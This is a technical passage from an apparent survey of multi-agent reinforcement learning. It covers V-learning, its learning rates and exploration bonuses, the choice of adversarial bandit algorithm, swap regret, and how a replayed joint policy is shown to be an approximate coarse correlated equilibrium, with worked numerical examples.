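This growth is called the curse of multiagency, and it occurs even when exploration isn't needed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a simulator that returns a next state for any state and joint action on request. About H³/ε² samples are enough for each combination of state, step and joint action, up to logarithms, but there are SH · ∏A_i combinations. The same product appeared in simulator-based guarantees for robust games, where players prepare for the worst case among transition probabilities close to the estimated ones. *Breaking the Joint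 Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) replaced it with the largest number of actions any one player has.

Dropping the transition model doesn't necessarily help either. The algorithm in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates values directly, but it still keeps an entry for every joint action and computes a CCE from those entries.

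### Writing down a joint policy

Even if the equilibrium were already known, a general joint policy could be too large to store. With ten players and ten actions each, it has 10^10 probabilities for each state and step, which take up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per probability. A product policy needs only 100 probabilities for each state and step, ten per player.

Some equilibria take much less space to write down than a general joint policy. A basic solution of a linear program, meaning one at a corner of the feasible set, has at most as many non-zero variables as the program has constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. Here there are 101 such constraints, so some CCE of the one-shot game puts positive probability on at most 101 of the ten billion joint actions. It is difficult to find such a CCE without first filling in the table.

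Low-regret learning in one-shot games doesn't need a table of joint actions. Each player only has to learn about its own ten actions, and the average play is a mixture of product policies, which takes 100 numbers per round to record. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, showed that CCE in stochastic games can also be learned without the number of samples growing exponentially with the number of players, whereas learning a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many samples in the worst case, even when the game has only one step.

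### What a full model is good for

The controller outputs a Markov policy, so the players can carry it out without replaying anything from the training record. In a small game, the policy is also short enough to inspect.

The controller can aim for a different equilibrium by changing only the one-shot problem. For a correlated equilibrium in which players hear one instruction at a time, it solves a linear program with a constraint for every instruction and every replacement. For a Nash equilibrium, it needs a Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game. The bound on episodes has the same order for these two equilibria as for a CCE, but the computation for Nash is PPAD-hard. In small games, where solving the one-shot problems is feasible, a Nash equilibrium needs no more data than a CCE under this guarantee.

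The proof bounds the average gap over all episodes, so the players also behave increasingly well during training. The hardness result of Foster and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to players who randomise independently in each episode, whereas here the controller correlates their actions.

The data can also be used to compute equilibria for rewards that were not used in training. In another version of the algorithm, Liu and colleagues set all rewards to zero during exploration, so the controller follows only the bonuses and sends the players where the model is most uncertain. Afterwards, a designer can combine the estimated transitions with any of N fixed sets of rewards and compute an equilibrium. With high probability, every Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium found this way is ε-approximate in the true game. The number of episodes has the same order as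 before and grows only logarithmically with N.

This flexibility requires more episodes. For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues prove that any method that explores without rewards needs a number of episodes proportional to A_1 × A_2. A method can avoid this scaling only if it uses the rewards to decide what to explore.

### When the whole-game method needs fewer episodes

V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes. Compared with that, estimating the whole game has one more factor of S and one fewer factor of H, as well as the product in place of A. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs fewer episodes when

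S · ∏A_i < H · A.

The table applies both formulas to a game with three actions per player, five states and twenty steps, for an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 20:

| Players | S · ∏A_i | H · A | Episodes, whole game | Episodes, V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 60 | 36 million | 48 million |
| 3 | 135 | 60 | 108 million | 48 million |
| 4 | 405 | 60 | 324 million | 48 million |
| 10 | 295,245 | 60 | 236 billion | 48 million |

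With two players, the whole-game method needs a quarter fewer episodes than V-learning, a margin that the missing constants could easily reverse. With four players, it needs almost seven times as many. If every player has A actions, the condition simplifies to S · A^(m−1) < H. With two players, the horizon must therefore exceed the number of states times the number of actions per player, and each further player multiplies that threshold by A.

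The comparison is less one-sided if the output has to be a Markov policy, which V-learning's isn't. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) give algorithms that learn a Markov CCE in on the order of H⁶S²A/ε² episodes. The whole-game method's rate depends on the number of states in the same way, so it needs fewer episodes than these algorithms when ∏A_i is below H²A. In the example, H²A is 1,200, so the whole-game method needs fewer episodes with six players, who have 729 joint actions, but not with seven, who have 2,187.

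## Running V-learning: value estimates and exploration

In V-learning, each player estimates only how much reward it can get from each state onward, so it doesn't need data on every joint action, as estimating the whole game would. The player chooses its actions by running a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for every state and step. Each algorithm uses only the payoff of the action taken, yet it keeps regret low even when the payoffs change arbitrarily from one round to the next.

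All players run the same procedure at the same time, each on its own data. The method is model-free in the sense used by Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, because the players update values directly from the rewards and states they observe, without estimating the transition probabilities.

### The training loop

Before the first episode, a player sets three things for every state s and step h. The value estimate V_h(s) starts at H + 1 − h, which is the most anyone could earn from step h to the end. The visit count starts at zero, and every action starts with the same probability. At each step h of each episode, the player then does the following:

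1. It draws an action a_h from its current probabilities for state s_h at step h, and observes its reward r_h and the next state s_{h+1}.
2. It adds one to the visit count for s_h at step h. Call the new count t.
3. It moves its raw estimate Ṽ towards what it has just seen:

   Ṽ_h(s_h) ← (1 − α_t) · Ṽ_h(s_h) + α_t · [ r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) + β_t ]

4. It caps the result at the highest possible value:

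   V_h(s_h) ← min{ H + 1 − h, Ṽ_h(s_h) }

5. It reports a loss of (H − r_h − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})) / H for the action a_h to the bandit for s_h and h, which returns new action probabilities.

Here α_t is the learning rate, β_t is the exploration bonus, and values after step H are zero. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the action brought a high reward or led to a state with a high estimated value. The player's choice of bandit algorithm determines how losses are turned into action probabilities.

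The bonus β_t appears in the value update but not in the loss. In the loss, it would be the same for every action at s_h, so it couldn't help the player choose between them. It influences the choice one step earlier by raising the estimated value of reaching s_h.

When the player updates step h, it has not yet updated step h + 1 in that episode. Information about a reward therefore moves back by at most one step per episode. In a twenty-step game, a reward found at the last step takes at least 19 more episodes to affect the estimate at the first step.

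V-learning requires little computation. Jin and colleagues note that a player performs a fixed number of operations plus one bandit update for each new observation. In each episode of the earlier example with five states and twenty steps, each player makes 20 small updates, whereas the controller of the whole-game method solves 100 linear programs.

### Values of states instead of values of joint actions

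The whole-game method keeps a value estimate for every state, step and joint action, or HS · ∏A_i estimates per player. A V-learning player keeps one for every state and step, or HS estimates. With five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, a V-learning player keeps 100 estimates regardless of the number of players, while the whole-game method keeps 900 per player with two players and about 5.9 million per player with ten.

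Mao and Başar say they estimate the values of states because each player sees only their own actions. The value of a joint action depends on what everyone did, so no player could fill in the larger table of joint-action values.

A player could store value estimates for its own actions in a table with HSA_i entries. But the estimates would go out of date as the other players learn, so always taking the action with the highest estimate, as in ordinary Q-learning, would be risky. The adversarial bandit algorithm doesn't require payoffs to stay the same, so the player can treat the others' changing behaviour as part of the environment.

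With a single player, this caution has no benefit. Jin and colleagues' bound for V-learning is H⁵SA/ε² episodes, while the best version of Q-learning needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε².

In the example, a player's working memory holds 100 values, 100 visit counts and 300 action probabilities. The player must also save its past action probabilities, because the output policy uses them, and this record grows with the number of episodes.

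To set the bonus, the players need rough upper bounds on the number of players and the number of episodes in advance. In Jin and colleagues' theorem, the bonus contains the logarithm of a product that includes both numbers, so overestimating the number of players a thousandfold adds only about 7 to the logarithm.

### Why recent visits count more

The learning rate is

α_t = (H + 1) / (H + t).

The learning rate comes from Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, who used it for a single learner. For H = 2, the rates on the first three visits are 1, 3/4 and 3/5. The first visit replaces the initial value, the second keeps a quarter of the old estimate, and the third keeps two-fifths. After three visits, the first has weight 1 · 1/4 · 2/5 = 0.1, the second has 3/4 · 2/5 = 0.3, and the third has 0.6. In general, the weight of visit i is proportional to i(i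 + 1)…(i + H − 1), which grows roughly as the H-th power of i.

Older visits should get less weight because the player computed their targets from worse estimates. Suppose that on those three visits, the next state's estimated value was 1, then 0.8, then 0.6, falling toward 0.5. Ignoring rewards and bonuses, equal weights would give 0.8, while the weights above give 0.7. With a long horizon, these lags add up because each step's estimate is computed from outdated estimates at the next step.

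The rate 1/t gives all observations equal weight. The problem is that the sum of a single observation's weights after each visit grows without limit. The first observation has weight 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. With α_t and H = 2, its weights are 1, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05, and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1.5. For any horizon H and any observation, the total is 1 + 1/H.

This total is the factor by which errors at one step can grow when they pass to the step before. Over H steps, errors grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below 2.72. With equal weights, the per-step factor increases with the number of visits, and compounding it over H steps gives a bound that is exponential in H.

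A rate of 1/√t has the opposite problem because it discounts old observations too quickly. After a million visits, its estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 2,000 observations, compared with about 174,000 for α_t when H = 10.

Even so, α_t wastes data. After 1,000 visits with H = 10, the most recent 100 visits carry 68% of the weight and the first 500 carry about 0.05%, so the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of about 174 observations. The sum of the squared weights measures this loss. It is 1/t for equal weights, and Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that it is at most 2H/t for the weights α_t produces. Targets range up to about H, so the random error is of order H · √(H/t) instead of H · √(1/t). Reaching a given accuracy then takes on the order of H times as many visits, which accounts for one of the five factors of H in V-learning's bound.

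Some versions of V-learning group visits into stages instead of weighting them individually. In *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first stage at each state lasts H visits. A player updates its value estimate only when a stage ends, using the data from that stage. In *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, each stage is at most 1 + 1/H times as long as the previous one. At the maximum growth rate, the latest stage eventually contains about 1/(H + 1) of all visits, so the player uses about the same recent share of its data as under α_t. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) adapts the stage lengths to the data, collecting more samples before an update when the feedback fluctuates more.

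### The size of the bonus

Jin and colleagues use a bonus of

β_t = c · √(H³ A_i · log(·) / t),

where c is a constant and the logarithm is the one described above. The bonus has to keep V_h(s) above what the player could earn from s onward by deviating from the plan that the training record defines. Two errors could push the estimate too low. One is bad luck in the sampled rewards and next states, which accounts for √(H³/t). The other is the player's own imperfect play. Its data show what it earned with the actions it chose, while a deviator would use the best fixed action, so the bonus must also cover the bandit's regret. That adds the factor A_i under the root.

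Old bonuses lose weight along with old observations. The weighted sum of all the bonuses in an estimate is never more than twice the latest one, so the large bonuses from the first few visits don't keep the estimate high forever.

Unlike the whole-game bonus, this bonus doesn't grow with the number of states. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) attributes the difference to data reuse. A player uses each observation once, together with a value estimate computed before that observation arrived, so the chance errors in the two are independent. The whole-game controller reuses its data, which is why its bonus contains a factor of √S.

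With five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, β_t is √(24,000/t), ignoring constants and logarithms, so it falls to 1 after 24,000 visits to a state. The whole-game bonus falls to 1 after 2,000 visits, but each joint action requires its own 2,000. The total is 18,000 visits to the state with two players and 118 million with ten.

### A reward behind twenty doors

Suppose player 1 walks down a corridor with 20 doors, one per step. Each door has four buttons. One opens the door, and the other three drop the player into a pit for the rest of the episode. The player receives its only reward, 1, at step 21 if it has passed every door. The other players' actions have no effect. The game has two states (corridor and pit), H = 21 and A = 4.

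Without optimism, all values start at zero and there is no bonus. Until the player reaches the end for the first time, every reward and every value is zero, so every button at every door produces the same loss of 1 and the bandits have nothing to learn from. A player guessing at random gets through all the doors with probability 1/4^20, about once in a trillion episodes.

Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe a similar "combination lock" for Q-learning. Their learner starts with zero values and uses the common ε-greedy rule, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and otherwise a random one. With H/2 doors, it needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes.

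In V-learning, the estimates start high and fall only when the player visits a state. The player keeps falling into the pit, so the estimates there decline as their bonuses shrink. The estimates for the corridor beyond the unopened doors stay at their maximum. Suppose that at step 6 the estimate is down to 3 for the pit but still 16 for the corridor. At door 5, a wrong button now produces a loss of (21 − 3)/21 = 0.86, and the right button a loss of (21 − 16)/21 = 0.24. The bandit can therefore learn to open door 5 even though the player has never earned a reward.

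Once the player opens door 5 regularly, the estimate for standing in front of it stays high. That estimate enters the losses at door 4, so the player has a reason to open door 4, and so on back to the start. If the stretch beyond door 5 held no reward, repeated visits would lower its estimates too, and the player would lose the reason to open door 5, then door 4, and so on back to the start.

High starting values are not enough without a bonus, because α_1 = 1 means the first visit to a door erases its starting value. A player pressing at random picks a wrong button three times out of four. Without a bonus, a wrong press on that first visit would lower the door's estimate to the pit's, and the player would have little reason to come back. The bonus keeps the estimate high while the player tries the other buttons. In games with random outcomes, it also protects good states from an unlucky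 first visit.

For an error of 1/2, meaning the player must collect the reward at least half the time, the formula H⁵SA/ε² gives 131 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. Blind guessing takes about a trillion episodes. The advantage depends on the corridor's length. With ten doors, guessing succeeds about once in a million episodes, while the formula gives about five million.

Optimism also doesn't guarantee that players will find rewards that require cooperation. Suppose each door opened only if two players both pressed the right button. If both always pressed a wrong one, their plan would be an exact CCE, because neither could open a door alone. V-learning's guarantee allows that outcome, even though both would prefer to reach the end.

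### From zero-sum to general-sum games

Bai and colleagues introduced V-learning in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games. The best earlier method needed on the order of H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes to find a Nash equilibrium, where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions. V-learning reduced AB to A + B and S² to S, but added two factors of H. Apart from the power of H, this bound matched the known lower bound of H³S(A + B)/ε².

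In October 2021, three groups independently extended the method to general-sum games with any number of players. Two of them included authors of the 2020 paper. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and A in the last column is the largest number of actions any player has:

| Work | Games | Equilibrium | Bonus | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2020 | Two-player zero-sum | Nash | √(H⁴A_i/t) | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² |
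| Song and colleagues, 2021 | General-sum | CCE | √(H³A_i/t) + H²/t | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Mao and Başar, 2021 | General-sum | CCE | √(H⁴A_i/t) | H⁶SA/ε² |
| Jin and colleagues, 2021 | General-sum | CCE | √(H³A_i/t) | H⁵SA/ε² |

The training loop hardly changed from the zero-sum case. The main difference is that the players need a shared seed after training to carry out the joint policy. The analysis also changed. Mao and Başar point out that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so a learner's progress can be measured against that value. A general-sum game can have many equilibria with different values, so Mao and Başar bound the CCE gap of the output policy instead.

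Song and colleagues adapted the 2020 algorithm and removed a factor of H from their bound by using parameter settings from Tian and colleagues. The extra term H²/t in their bonus matters only for the first H/A_i or so visits to a state. Mao and Başar used a different bandit algorithm, and their bound has one more factor of H. Jin and colleagues proved that V-learning works with any adversarial bandit algorithm whose regret stays low when visits are weighted by the weights that α_t produces.

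## Choosing the adversarial bandit algorithm at each state

V-learning does not specify which bandit algorithm a player uses to turn its losses into action probabilities. The choice affects how many episodes the players need and which kind of equilibrium they learn.

### Why an ordinary bandit method fails

Many bandit methods assume that each action has a fixed average payoff, which a learner can find by trying the action often enough. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB), for example, adds a bonus to each action's average payoff so far and takes the action with the highest total. An action's bonus shrinks each time it is tried.

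Suppose two UCB players repeat a one-shot game in which both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, and both break ties in favour of action 1. Both play action 1, then both play action 2. The two actions now look equally good, so both players return to action 1, and the cycle repeats forever. They never earn anything, although either player would have earned 1 in half the rounds by sticking to one action. Their regret therefore grows by 1/2 per round, and their average play has a CCE gap of 1/2 however long they play.

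In a stochastic game, losses can change even when the other players have no effect, because the loss at step h includes the estimated value of the next state, which falls during training. In the corridor with twenty doors, the loss for pressing a wrong button at door 5 rises from 0.24 to 0.86 as the estimated value of the pit falls.

An adversarial bandit algorithm allows losses to depend in any way on what happened before. On the i-th visit to a state, the player chooses a distribution θ_i over its actions, whose expected losses form a vector ℓ_i with entries between 0 and 1. The player sees a noisy loss only for the action it takes. The noise comes from the other players' random choices and the random next state.

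### The condition on regret

Low regret in the usual sense isn't enough for V-learning, because its value estimates give recent visits more weight. Let α_t^i be the weight of visit i in the estimate after t visits. Jin and colleagues require that, for every visit count t and every δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · [ ⟨θ_i, ℓ_i⟩ − ℓ_i(a) ] ≤ ξ(t) for every action a.

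Here ⟨θ_i, ℓ_i⟩ is the player's expected loss on visit i, and ξ(t) is a bound that may also depend on the number of actions and on log(1/δ).

The weights can make a large difference. If H = 10 and a player does as well as the best action for 900 visits, then loses 1 more than that action on each of the next 100, the player's unweighted average regret is 0.1 but the weighted regret is 0.68.

The bound has to hold at every visit count because the player updates its value estimate on every visit, and each update affects the estimates for earlier steps. The weights also change with t, so low weighted regret after 1,000 visits doesn't imply low weighted regret after 500.

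The bounds need to hold with high probability because a single failure could push a value estimate below what a deviator could earn. In the game with five states, twenty steps and two players, 48 million episodes produce 1.92 billion visits, counting each player's visits separately. With one bound per visit, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 99% if each fails with probability δ below about 5 in a trillion. Such a small δ is tolerable because log(1/δ) is only about 26.

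Jin and colleagues also need an upper bound on the running total ξ(1) + … + ξ(t) that is concave in t, meaning that it grows more and more slowly. The sum of these bounds over all states is then largest when visits are spread evenly, so the proof holds however often each state is visited.

### One update

The methods that meet this condition estimate losses in much the same way. After taking action a, the player sets

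estimated loss of a = observed loss / (θ(a) + γ),

and it sets the estimated losses of all other actions to zero. Dividing by θ(a) compensates for seeing the loss only when the player takes the action. Without γ, the estimate would be correct on average, but it could be enormous. An action with probability 0.001 and a loss of 0.6 would get an estimate of 600. With γ = 0.05, the estimate is about 12. This technique, called implicit exploration, makes estimates too low on average, but it allows bounds that hold with high probability. The bias fades because γ shrinks as visits accumulate.

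The player then multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, take a player with two actions who starts from equal probabilities. Mao and Başar set both η and γ to √(log A / (A t)), which is 0.589 for A = 2 and t = 1. If the player takes action 1 and observes a scaled loss of 0.6:

- The estimated loss of action 1 is 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.589) = 0.551, and that of action 2 is 0.
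- The factor for action 1 is exp(−0.589 · 0.551) = 0.723, and that for action 2 is 1.
- The new probability of action 1 is 0.723 / 1.723, or about 0.42, and that of action 2 is about 0.58.

Without γ, the estimated loss would have been 1.2 and the probability of action 1 would have fallen to 0.33. Mao and Başar's method also mixes in the uniform policy.

### Follow-the-regularised-leader and the factor of H

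The "leader" is the action with the lowest total estimated loss so far. Always following it would make the player predictable, so follow-the-regularised-leader adds a penalty for straying from equal probabilities. With the penalty that Jin and colleagues use, the policy for the next visit is

θ_{t+1}(a) proportional to exp( −η_t · Σ_{i=1}^{t} (α_t^i / α_t^t) · ℓ̂_i(a) ),

where ℓ̂_i(a) is the estimated loss of a on visit i. Each past loss counts in proportion to its weight in the value estimate, and the newest counts in full. With H = 2, the losses from the first three visits enter with factors of 1/6, 1/2 and 1.

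Every new visit changes the weights of all past visits but preserves the ratio between any two of them. The player can therefore keep one running total per action and rescale it, rather than recalculate over the whole history.

The weights are also where a factor of H enters. Suppose the step size and the exploration term are both x · √(log A / (A t)) for some constant x. Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term for noise, the weighted regret is at most

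(4H/x + 3x) · √(A/t).

The term with 4H/x comes from adapting too slowly. It is proportional to the weight of the newest visit, which can be as large as 2H/t. If all visits counted equally, that weight would be 1/t and the term wouldn't depend on H. The term with 3x comes from reacting too strongly to noisy estimates.

Jin and colleagues choose x = √H, which makes both parts of order √H and the weighted regret of order √(HA/t). The choice makes sense because recent visits dominate the weights, so the player effectively learns from about t/H visits. Replacing t with t/H in the usual step size √(log A / (A t)) gives exactly their step size.

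The bonus must cover this regret. Losses are rewards divided by H, so the regret in reward units is H · √(HA/t) = √(H³A/t), which matches the bonus in V-learning. If K episodes spread evenly over S states, each state gets K/S visits at a given step, and the typical bonus is √(H³SA/K). Summing over the H steps gives √(H⁵SA/K), which falls to ε after H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

### Mirror descent and the mix with the uniform policy

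Mao and Başar use online mirror descent. Their learner applies each new estimated loss to its current policy, as in the worked update, instead of keeping totals of past losses. With a constant step size and equal weights, this gives the same policies as follow-the-regularised-leader. With a shrinking step size, the two methods can behave very differently.

Suppose a learner sees the losses of both its actions and uses a step size of 1/√t. Action 1 loses 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and nothing afterwards. Action 2 loses nothing in those rounds and then 1 in each of the next 3,000. By round 1,000, mirror descent has cut the probability of action 1 to about 10⁻²⁷. The later steps are smaller, so reversing this takes longer, and the two actions aren't equally likely again until about round 3,900. The learner loses about 2,900 in total, while always playing action 1 would have lost 1,000.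 If both phases were ten times as long, the regret would be about ten times as large, so the regret per round doesn't shrink.

Follow-the-regularised-leader avoids this because it applies the current step size to the total of all past losses. The losses in rounds 1,001 to 2,000 cancel those in the first 1,000, so the learner switches at about round 2,000. It loses about 1,000, hardly more than the best fixed action.

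Orabona and Pál proved that mirror descent's regret can grow linearly in this way. Mao and Başar prevent this with a stabilisation technique from Fang and colleagues, which mixes some of the initial uniform policy into every new policy. This keeps each action's probability from falling so low that it takes thousands of rounds to recover.

Mao and Başar adjust the size of the mix to suit V-learning's weights. After visit t, the share of the uniform policy is

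1 − √(t/(t + 1)) · t/(t + H).

With twenty steps, this is 97% after the first visit, 17% after 100 visits and 1% after 2,000. In the worked update, the mix would raise the probability of action 1 from 0.42 to 0.497. The mix also reduces the influence of old losses, much as the weights do in follow-the-regularised-leader.

The extra factor of H in Mao and Başar's bound of H⁶SA/ε² episodes comes from the step size. They use x = 1, so slow adaptation contributes 4H and the weighted regret is of order H√(A/t). In units of reward, this is √(H⁴A/t), and the extra H under the root becomes the extra factor of H in the number of episodes.

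With H = 20 steps, 4H/x + 3x is 83 for x = 1 and about 31 for x = √20. Mirror descent could also use the larger value, because the mix depends only on the ratio between consecutive step sizes, and multiplying all of them by √H leaves that ratio unchanged. If the exploration term were enlarged by the same factor, Mao and Başar's proof would give a regret of order √(HA/t) and therefore H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

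### Restarting the bandit

Another option is to avoid weighted regret. In the version of V-learning with stages, from *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a player also restarts the bandit at the end of each stage by setting the loss totals to zero and returning to equal probabilities. All visits within a stage count equally, so the player can use any standard adversarial bandit algorithm that has low regret with high probability.

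The paper uses Exp3 with implicit exploration, often called Exp3-IX. Exp3 makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−η × its total estimated loss), where η is the step size. The step size can stay constant within a stage because the player knows in advance how long the stage will last.

Restarting doesn't remove the factor of H. The player discards old visits instead of giving them less weight, which leaves only the latest stage, or about 1/H of all visits. In a twenty-step game, that is about 100 visits out of 2,000. The average regret for a stage with n visits is of order √(A/n), so substituting n = t/H gives √(HA/t), the same as follow-the-regularised-leader with weights.

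| Method | Regret after t visits | Episodes for a CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-regularised-leader, Jin and colleagues | √(HA/t) | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Stabilised mirror descent, Mao and Başar | H√(A/t) | H⁶SA/ε² |
| Exp3-IX with restarts, *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms* | √(HA/t) | H⁵SA/ε² |

Daskalakis and colleagues also restart the bandits in their algorithm for learning a Markov CCE. They chose Exp3-IX mainly because it is simple, and note that any adversarial bandit algorithm with a high-probability guarantee would work.

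*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (November 2026) uses more feedback than the loss of a single action. It considers games in which a player's immediate reward depends only on the state, its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand. A player who knows its reward function and observes the aggregate can calculate the immediate reward every action would have earned. The paper's version of Exp3-IX uses this information for all actions and predicts the next immediate losses from past ones.

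Accurate predictions tighten the regret bound for each stage, but the overall bound is still H⁵SA/ε² episodes because the player has to estimate the value of the next state from the action it took. That value makes up most of the loss early in an episode. At the first step of a twenty-step game, for example, the immediate reward accounts for at most a twentieth of the range of the loss.

The fast rates in Yorulmaz and Basar and in *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) require exact expected payoffs, which learners who see only their own episodes don't have. For these learners, Jin and colleagues suggest that a bandit algorithm whose regret bound depends on the size of the actual losses might remove one factor of H.

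### Swap regret and correlated equilibria

Players can learn a correlated equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing its response to individual instructions, by running V-learning with a different bandit. The bandit needs low *swap* regret. For every function φ that replaces each action b with some action φ(b), the following must hold with high probability:

Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · Σ_b θ_i(b) · [ ℓ_i(b) − ℓ_i(φ(b)) ] ≤ ξ_sw(t).

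In the earlier three-action game, players who cycle through (A, A), (B, B) and (D, D) have no ordinary regret, but their average swap regret is 1/3, the gain from replacing D with A.

Blum and Mansour found a general way to turn a method with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs one copy of the method for each of its actions. The copy for action b proposes a distribution q_b of actions to play instead of b. The player then looks for a distribution θ that these replacements leave unchanged:

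θ(a) = Σ_b θ(b) · q_b(a) for every action a.

With two actions, suppose the copy for action 1 proposes (0.7, 0.3) and the copy for action 2 proposes (0.2, 0.8). The solution is θ = (0.4, 0.6), because 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.4. Playing θ is the same as drawing an action b from θ and then drawing the final action from the proposal of b's copy. Each copy receives a share of the loss proportional to θ(b). If b's copy has low regret, no single replacement for b would have done much better, and adding up the copies' regrets gives the player's swap regret.

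Jin and colleagues apply this construction to follow-the-regularised-leader with V-learning's weights. The swap regret is of order A√(H/t), which is √A times the ordinary regret. The number of episodes grows with the square of the regret, so the players need on the order of H⁵SA²/ε² episodes. With ten actions per player, this is ten times the bound for a CCE. Each player must also store an A × A table of loss totals for every state and step, and solve a small system of linear equations on every visit. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms* obtains the same bound using restarts.

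For a correlated equilibrium, Song and colleagues' bound is H⁶SA²/ε², a factor of H higher than Jin and colleagues', although the two groups' bounds for a CCE match. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to their slightly different swap-regret algorithm, in which the player draws one of the copies, draws an action from that copy's proposal, and updates only that copy with the result. For the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, and an error of 1, the formulas give 48 million episodes for a CCE, 144 million for a correlated equilibrium with Jin and colleagues' method, and 2.9 billion with Song and colleagues'.

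*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) reaches correlated equilibria through policy optimisation instead of V-learning. Its analysis also leads to weighted regret, but the weights depend on how much the players' policies change during training, so no player knows them in advance and the bandit algorithms have to adapt to them. In V-learning, the weights depend only on H and the visit count.

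V-learning finds correlated equilibria in which no player can gain by deviating when they receive one recommended action at a time and can use the history of the episode to decide whether to follow it. These need not be normal-form correlated equilibria.

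## Extracting the joint policy and proving it is an equilibrium

After training, each player has a record of the action probabilities it used at every visit to every state. The players build a joint policy by replaying entries from these records in a particular random order, and the proof that this policy is an approximate CCE follows the same order.

### Replaying the record

Before an episode starts, all players receive the same random seed. They use it to decide which entries to replay, and each player then picks its actions with its own independent randomness. The procedure is:

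1. Draw an episode number k uniformly from 1 to K.
2. At each step h, observe the state s_h and look up how many times the players had visited it at step h before episode k. Call this number t.
3. Draw one of these t visits. Visit i has probability α_t^i, the weight it has in V-learning's value estimate after t visits.
4. Play the action probabilities from that visit.
5. Replace k with the number of the episode in which that visit took place, and move on to the next step.

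The players jump to an earlier episode at every step because of how V-learning updates its values. When a player visited a state for the i-th time, in episode k_i, it updated its estimate with the reward plus the next state's estimated value, which it had computed entirely from visits before episode k_i. To earn roughly the estimated value, the players have to continue with the record as it stood when episode k_i began. Jin and colleagues note that, apart from the bonuses, the value estimate at the starting state is a noisy estimate of what the output policy earns.

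If the players had never visited s_h at step h before episode k, they have nothing to replay, so Song and colleagues let them take any actions for the rest of the episode.

Bai and colleagues introduced this procedure for two-player zero-sum games and called the results "certified policies". They had shown that a learner's upper and lower value estimates converge to the Nash equilibrium value, but not that the policies used in training would do well against an opponent's best response. Their first version was for a form of Q-learning. It sampled only from past visits at which both players had taken the same actions as in the current step, so each player had to observe the other's action. The version for V-learning needs only the states.

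### A two-step example

Suppose a game has two steps and the players train for six episodes, all starting in s_1. At step 2, they reached state X in episodes 1, 3, 4 and 6, and state Y in episodes 2 and 5.

Suppose the players draw k = 5. They had visited s_1 four times before that episode, and with H = 2 the weights of these visits are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. They draw the fourth visit, so each player uses the action probabilities it had at s_1 in episode 4. The game then moves to X. Before episode 4, the players had visited X in episodes 1 and 3, with weights 0.25 and 0.75. They draw the later visit and use their action probabilities at X from episode 3. They ignore the recorded visits to X in episodes 4 and 6.

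The table shows everything that can happen after the players draw k = 5:

| Episode replayed at step 1 | Probability | Episode replayed in X | Episode replayed in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | None available | None available |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1 | None available |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 (probability 1/4) or 3 (probability 3/4) | 2 |

The players' actions in X depend on which episode they replayed at step 1, so the output policy isn't Markov. In longer games, their actions also depend on the states they pass through, because X and Y lead them to replay different past episodes.

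### Why all players need the same draw

The players see the same states, so they agree on how often they visited each one and in which episodes. If they also share a seed, they draw the same visit at every step without further communication. Mao and Başar compare the seed to the "trusted coordinator" who tells the players what to do in the usual description of a correlated equilibrium.

If the players drew visits separately, they would combine policies that they had never used together. Suppose they face Hawk-Dove at some state in the last step. They played (a1, b2) in visits to that state with a total weight of 1/4, and (a2, b1) in visits with a total weight of 3/4. With a shared draw, the row player earns 4 on average and the column player earns 2. By committing to one action, the row player could get at most 3.75 and the column player at most 1.75, so neither gains by deviating.

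With separate draws, both players fight in three episodes out of sixteen. The row player's average falls to 3.625 and the column player's to 1.625. Their best fixed actions still yield 3.75 and 1.75, so each can now gain 1/8 by deviating.

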